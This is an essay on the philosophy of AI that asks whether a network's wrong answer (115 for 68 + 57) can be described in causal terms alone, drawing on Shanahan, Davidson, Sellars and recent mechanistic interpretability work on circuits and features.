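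Developers could train a chatbot only on conversations in which it accepted sound objections and resisted unsound ones. The updates might strengthen its ability to tell them apart, much as Jones gets better at carrying by practising after she has seen her mistake. The developers would still be choosing the examples, whereas Sellars's child eventually learns to train herself. Demski suggests that something similar may be possible because people recognise correct usage better than they produce it. A model with the same advantage could identify its own mistakes and train on the corrections, but it would also reinforce any mistake it failed to recognise.

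## Could AI behaviour be described in causal terms alone?

An engineer could describe a model that trains on its own corrections without using the word "mistake". She would say that the model gives one output a low score, writes another, and becomes more likely to write the second after an update. People who think such causal descriptions are enough may hold any of three theses:

- Scientists should prefer causal terms when they study AI. This is a rule of method.
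- Normative descriptions of AI can be true, but only because of causal facts and what people want. This is a reduction.
- No normative description of AI is true. This is elimination.

The rule of method doesn't imply either of the others. A doctor can describe a tumour in causal terms without doubting that it is bad to have one.

### A rule about words

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a good argument for the rule. The prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" leads a model to "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" leads to "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed leads to "the Shire". A reader sees a fact, a line from a rhyme and an event in a novel, but according to Shanahan the model does the same thing each time, producing a likely continuation. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country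 to the south of Rwanda is" is therefore different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

He accepts some loose use of mental words. People say that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, which is harmless because nobody goes on to treat the watch as if it could understand them. But telling a language model to "think step by step" can improve its answers, which makes it easier to forget that the mental words are shorthand.

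Some readers took Shanahan to be denying that chatbots could ever have beliefs. He replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he was discussing when to use certain words, not what exists. He thinks the word "belief" is used most naturally for someone who can check whether a pot is full of water and change what she says as a result. A simple chatbot can't do that, but he thinks we can be less cautious about using the word as developers add cameras, web access and the ability to run code. By his standard, less caution is needed than in 2022, because many chatbots can now search the web.

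Shanahan's warnings concern words such as "knows" and "believes" more than "correct" and "wrong". An encyclopedia's entries can be wrong even though it has no beliefs. A researcher could follow all of his advice and still report that a model got a third of the capitals wrong.

A rule that AI behaviour be described only in causal terms doesn't determine which causal terms to use. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why someone who insists on a hard-nosed description should say that models do anything with words or tokens. One could describe only numbers, or voltages in a chip. Scientists choose a level of description according to what they want to explain, which is sometimes why a model makes mistakes.

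### Causal facts and human interests

The reduction explains why whether 115 counts as a mistake depends on what the makers wanted. "The network got 68 + 57 wrong" would mean roughly that it answered 115 and that somebody wanted 125. On this reading, the sentence is true without the network having any mysterious extra property.

Selected functions don't fit this formula, because they don't depend on what anyone wants now. But a reductionist can add the history of training to her account.

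Kripke raised a more serious difficulty about the designer of a calculating machine, which applies here because the sceptic can also ask what the network's makers mean by "addition". The reduction may still be right about AI, but it reduces the norms to causal facts only if someone can also explain human meaning and intention in causal terms.

### Brains have causes too

Eliminativists start from the claim that every output is equally a product of training. The network uses the same weights and the same kind of arithmetic when it answers 38 to 19 + 19 as when it answers 115 to 68 + 57. Eliminativists argue that if both answers can be completely explained without mentioning a mistake, there was no mistake. Dewhurst's claim that machines never miscompute applies this thesis to computation.

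The argument seems to prove too much. When Jones answers 115, her answer is a product of her brain and her schooling, just as 125 would have been. If her brain's activity has a complete causal explanation, as most neuroscientists assume, the same reasoning implies that she never makes mistakes either, and that nobody, including the eliminativist, is justified in believing anything. Someone could accept these conclusions, but the thesis would then no longer be specific to AI.

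Scientists already study brains and artificial neural networks in similar ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Similarly, when researchers disable attention heads, which are components of a language model, later components can partly compensate. In both cases, the effect depends on what the disabled part did and on how the rest of the system responds. A biologist can explain the finch's song in these causal terms and still judge that the bird sang it badly.

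Researchers can read every weight in a network but can't record every neuron in Jones's brain. The eliminativist might offer this as one reason to think that people and models differ in kind, but it is a difference in what researchers can observe. Jones would still make mistakes if they could record all her neurons.

Shanahan offers a better candidate. He says a language model by itself can't check its words against reality or apply any other external test of truth, such as agreement with other speakers. This is a real difference from Jones, and it may be a reason to deny that the model has beliefs. But the argument now depends on what the model can't do, and no longer on the fact that training produced every output. A camera and a search tool would remove much of the difference, although training and inputs would still fully explain the model's outputs.

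The same is true if the eliminativist appeals to consciousness or to membership of a community. Either criterion might exclude today's models, but the eliminativist would need a separate argument for it. The absence of a word from a causal account isn't enough, since a banknote can be counterfeit even though a complete chemical description of it doesn't include that fact.

### One event, two descriptions

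Davidson tried to show how thoughts could be part of the physical world without laws that translate mental descriptions into physical ones. He published this view in 1970 and called it anomalous monism. Davidson held that wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers them. If Jones's thought that the total is 125 causes her hand to write "125", then a strict law covers those two events. But he also held that no strict law connects thoughts, described as thoughts, with physical events.

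These claims look inconsistent, but he reconciled them by identifying each thought with a physical event. Jones's thought is also an event in her brain, and a law covers it under its physical description. The view is called "monism" because it holds that there is only one kind of event, and "anomalous" because it holds that events don't fall under strict laws when described as mental.

Davidson denied such laws because interpreters have to ascribe thoughts that make the speaker mostly rational, and physics has no equivalent requirement. If Jones writes "125" and then insists that this is less than 100, an interpreter may change her mind about what Jones was thinking while writing it, even though no measurement of that earlier brain event has changed.

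The physical half of this view fits computer models very well, because anyone with the files can calculate what a network will do. The other half is less convincing for the addition network. Once someone has specified addition as the standard, a one-line program can sort all its answers into right and wrong without anyone interpreting the network as rational. That half fits a chatbot better. Whether "Sydney" expresses a false belief about Australia's capital depends on much else that the chatbot says, so there may be no exact rule for deriving its beliefs, if it has any, from its activations.

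Critics, including the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, have objected that Davidson's view gives an event's mental properties no role in what the event causes. If Jones's brain event moves her hand because of its physical properties, it seems to make no difference that the event was a thought about 125.

### Reducible in one sense only

O'Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, reads Sellars as wanting a causal explanation of how norm-governed patterns of behaviour arise and persist, as well as an assurance that each thought is a physical event. Sellars contrasted a "manifest image", in which people think and act for reasons, with a "scientific image" of the world. He wrote that the difference between thinkers and the creatures that came before them is irreducible in the manifest image but in some sense reducible in the scientific one. On O'Shea's reading, norms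 are conceptually irreducible but causally reducible.

O'Shea explains this with an example from Millikan, the German word "rot", which means red. Someone could describe how Germans respond to red things, how they train their children to speak, and who trained them, without using the word "means". Millikan thinks this description could state the facts that make "'rot' means red" true. O'Shea calls this more controversial than the claim that the description explains how those facts came about. But people say "'rot' means red" for a different purpose, which is to get an English speaker to use "rot" as she already uses "red".

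"115 is wrong" could work the same way. A causal account might explain why teachers say it, how they learned to and what their pupils do next. But a teacher who says it is telling a pupil to stop relying on 115, and someone could understand the whole causal account without telling anyone to do that.

If this is right, elimination is mistaken, and the reduction is right about explanation but wrong if it claims that causal words could replace normative ones. O'Shea admits that the causal explanation is unfinished. For a trained network, records of the training data and updates would supply much of it, but they wouldn't show whether the network takes part in the practice of correcting answers or is only something that people in the practice talk about.

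### Does interpretability manage without norms?

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by its internal workings, is probably the most causal way of studying AI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it by explanations that are about the network rather than the product around it, refer to real entities, trace a continuous chain from cause to effect, and can turn out to be false. They contrast such explanations with "telic" ones, which cite a purpose.

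Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give a common measure of how badly a circuit does:

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x) = g(x)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $S(x)$ is the circuit's output and $g(x)$ is the whole network's. The bracket equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose $X$ contains the 3,249 training sums and 68 + 57. A circuit that added perfectly would have an error of 1/3,250, because it would answer 125 where the network answers 115. The measure sets a standard for the researchers' explanation, but it doesn't imply that the network ought to add.

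Other definitions are less neutral. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines circuits as the smallest subnetworks "responsible for performing a given task". When the network answers 68 + 57 with 115, the circuit fails if the task is addition but succeeds if the task is to produce whatever the network produces. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to specify what they want to explain before choosing whether to study neurons, features or circuits. For this network, researchers would have to decide whether 115 is part of the behaviour or a departure from it.

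Researchers who talk about "the algorithm" in a network also assume that there is only one. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

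The researchers tested candidate algorithms against the network by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched several places in the network. Many circuits also had zero error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

These results come from tiny networks, and stricter tests might rule out some of the candidates. But the results are hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which a good explanation should match step by step. The weights were the same for every candidate, so picking one as *the* algorithm requires a further reason, such as simplicity or usefulness. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for any explanation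 that lets them predict or control the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the interpreter's purposes. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Interpretability therefore depends on the researchers' values, but this doesn't show that the model itself is subject to norms, just as a geologist's interest in certain layers of rock doesn't show that the rocks are.

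Claims about representation are different. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that "feature" may refer to a single neuron, a direction in the activations or a node in a circuit. Researchers may call any of these "the feature for X". Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Researchers test the last condition by copying activations from an input that has the property into the model's processing of an input that lacks it, then checking whether the model treats the second input as having the property.

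Intervening on a model's activations is a causal test, but its result can be described in two ways. One is that the model mistook the input for one with property X. The other is that the activations stand for "X, or a researcher's intervention", in which case the model misrepresented nothing. For example, when researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, Claude described its own physical form as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz say that calling this a misapplication requires a standard independent of what seems correct to whoever applies the concept. One option is that the feature has the function of representing the bridge.

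A researcher could describe a network's feature in purely causal terms by giving the feature a number and listing what activates it and what it changes. But she could not then say that the feature was active in error. So interpretability researchers can find circuits without applying norms to the network, but they rely on such norms when they say that the network misrepresents something.

### Two reports on 68 + 57

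Suppose two people write reports on the addition network. Like the network, the reports and the group of units they mention are invented. The causal report reads:

The training set contained every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 56, with its sum. One group of units is active for 1,341 of these pairs, and switching it off lowers the network's output by 10 each time. For "68 + 57", the group stays inactive and the network outputs 115. When we switch the group on, it outputs 125.

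The normative report reads:

> The makers sold this network to shops as a calculator for numbers below 100. Its answer to 68 + 57 is wrong, because the sum is 125. They should repair it or refund the buyers.

| | Causal report | Normative report |
|---|---|---|
| What a reader can predict | The network will output 115 again, and 125 if someone switches the group on | Shopkeepers who notice the answer will complain |
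| What a reader can repair | She knows where to intervene, but not which output to aim for | She knows which output to aim for, but not where to intervene |
| What a reader can demand | Nothing | A repair or a refund from the makers |
| What is lost without this report | Why the answer was 115, and which other sums may be affected | Any reason to change the network |

A reductionist might add to the causal report that the makers wanted the answer 125. An engineer could use that as a target, but it wouldn't establish that the shopkeepers are owed a refund. Suppose the makers secretly wanted a model of pupils' mistakes and advertised it as a calculator. They got the answer they wanted, but they still owe the shopkeepers a working calculator because they promised one. The reductionist therefore has to include promises among her facts and explain what a promise is without saying what anyone owes.

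Each report can also mislead someone who has only that one. If the makers had only the normative report, they might add "68 + 57 = 125" to the training data and retrain the network until it gives that answer. The network could learn this sum as an exception and still answer 116 to 69 + 57. An engineer who had only the causal report, and had heard that buyers preferred 125, might leave the group of units switched on for every input. The network would then answer 123 to 61 + 52, and she could not tell from her report that this was worse than 113.
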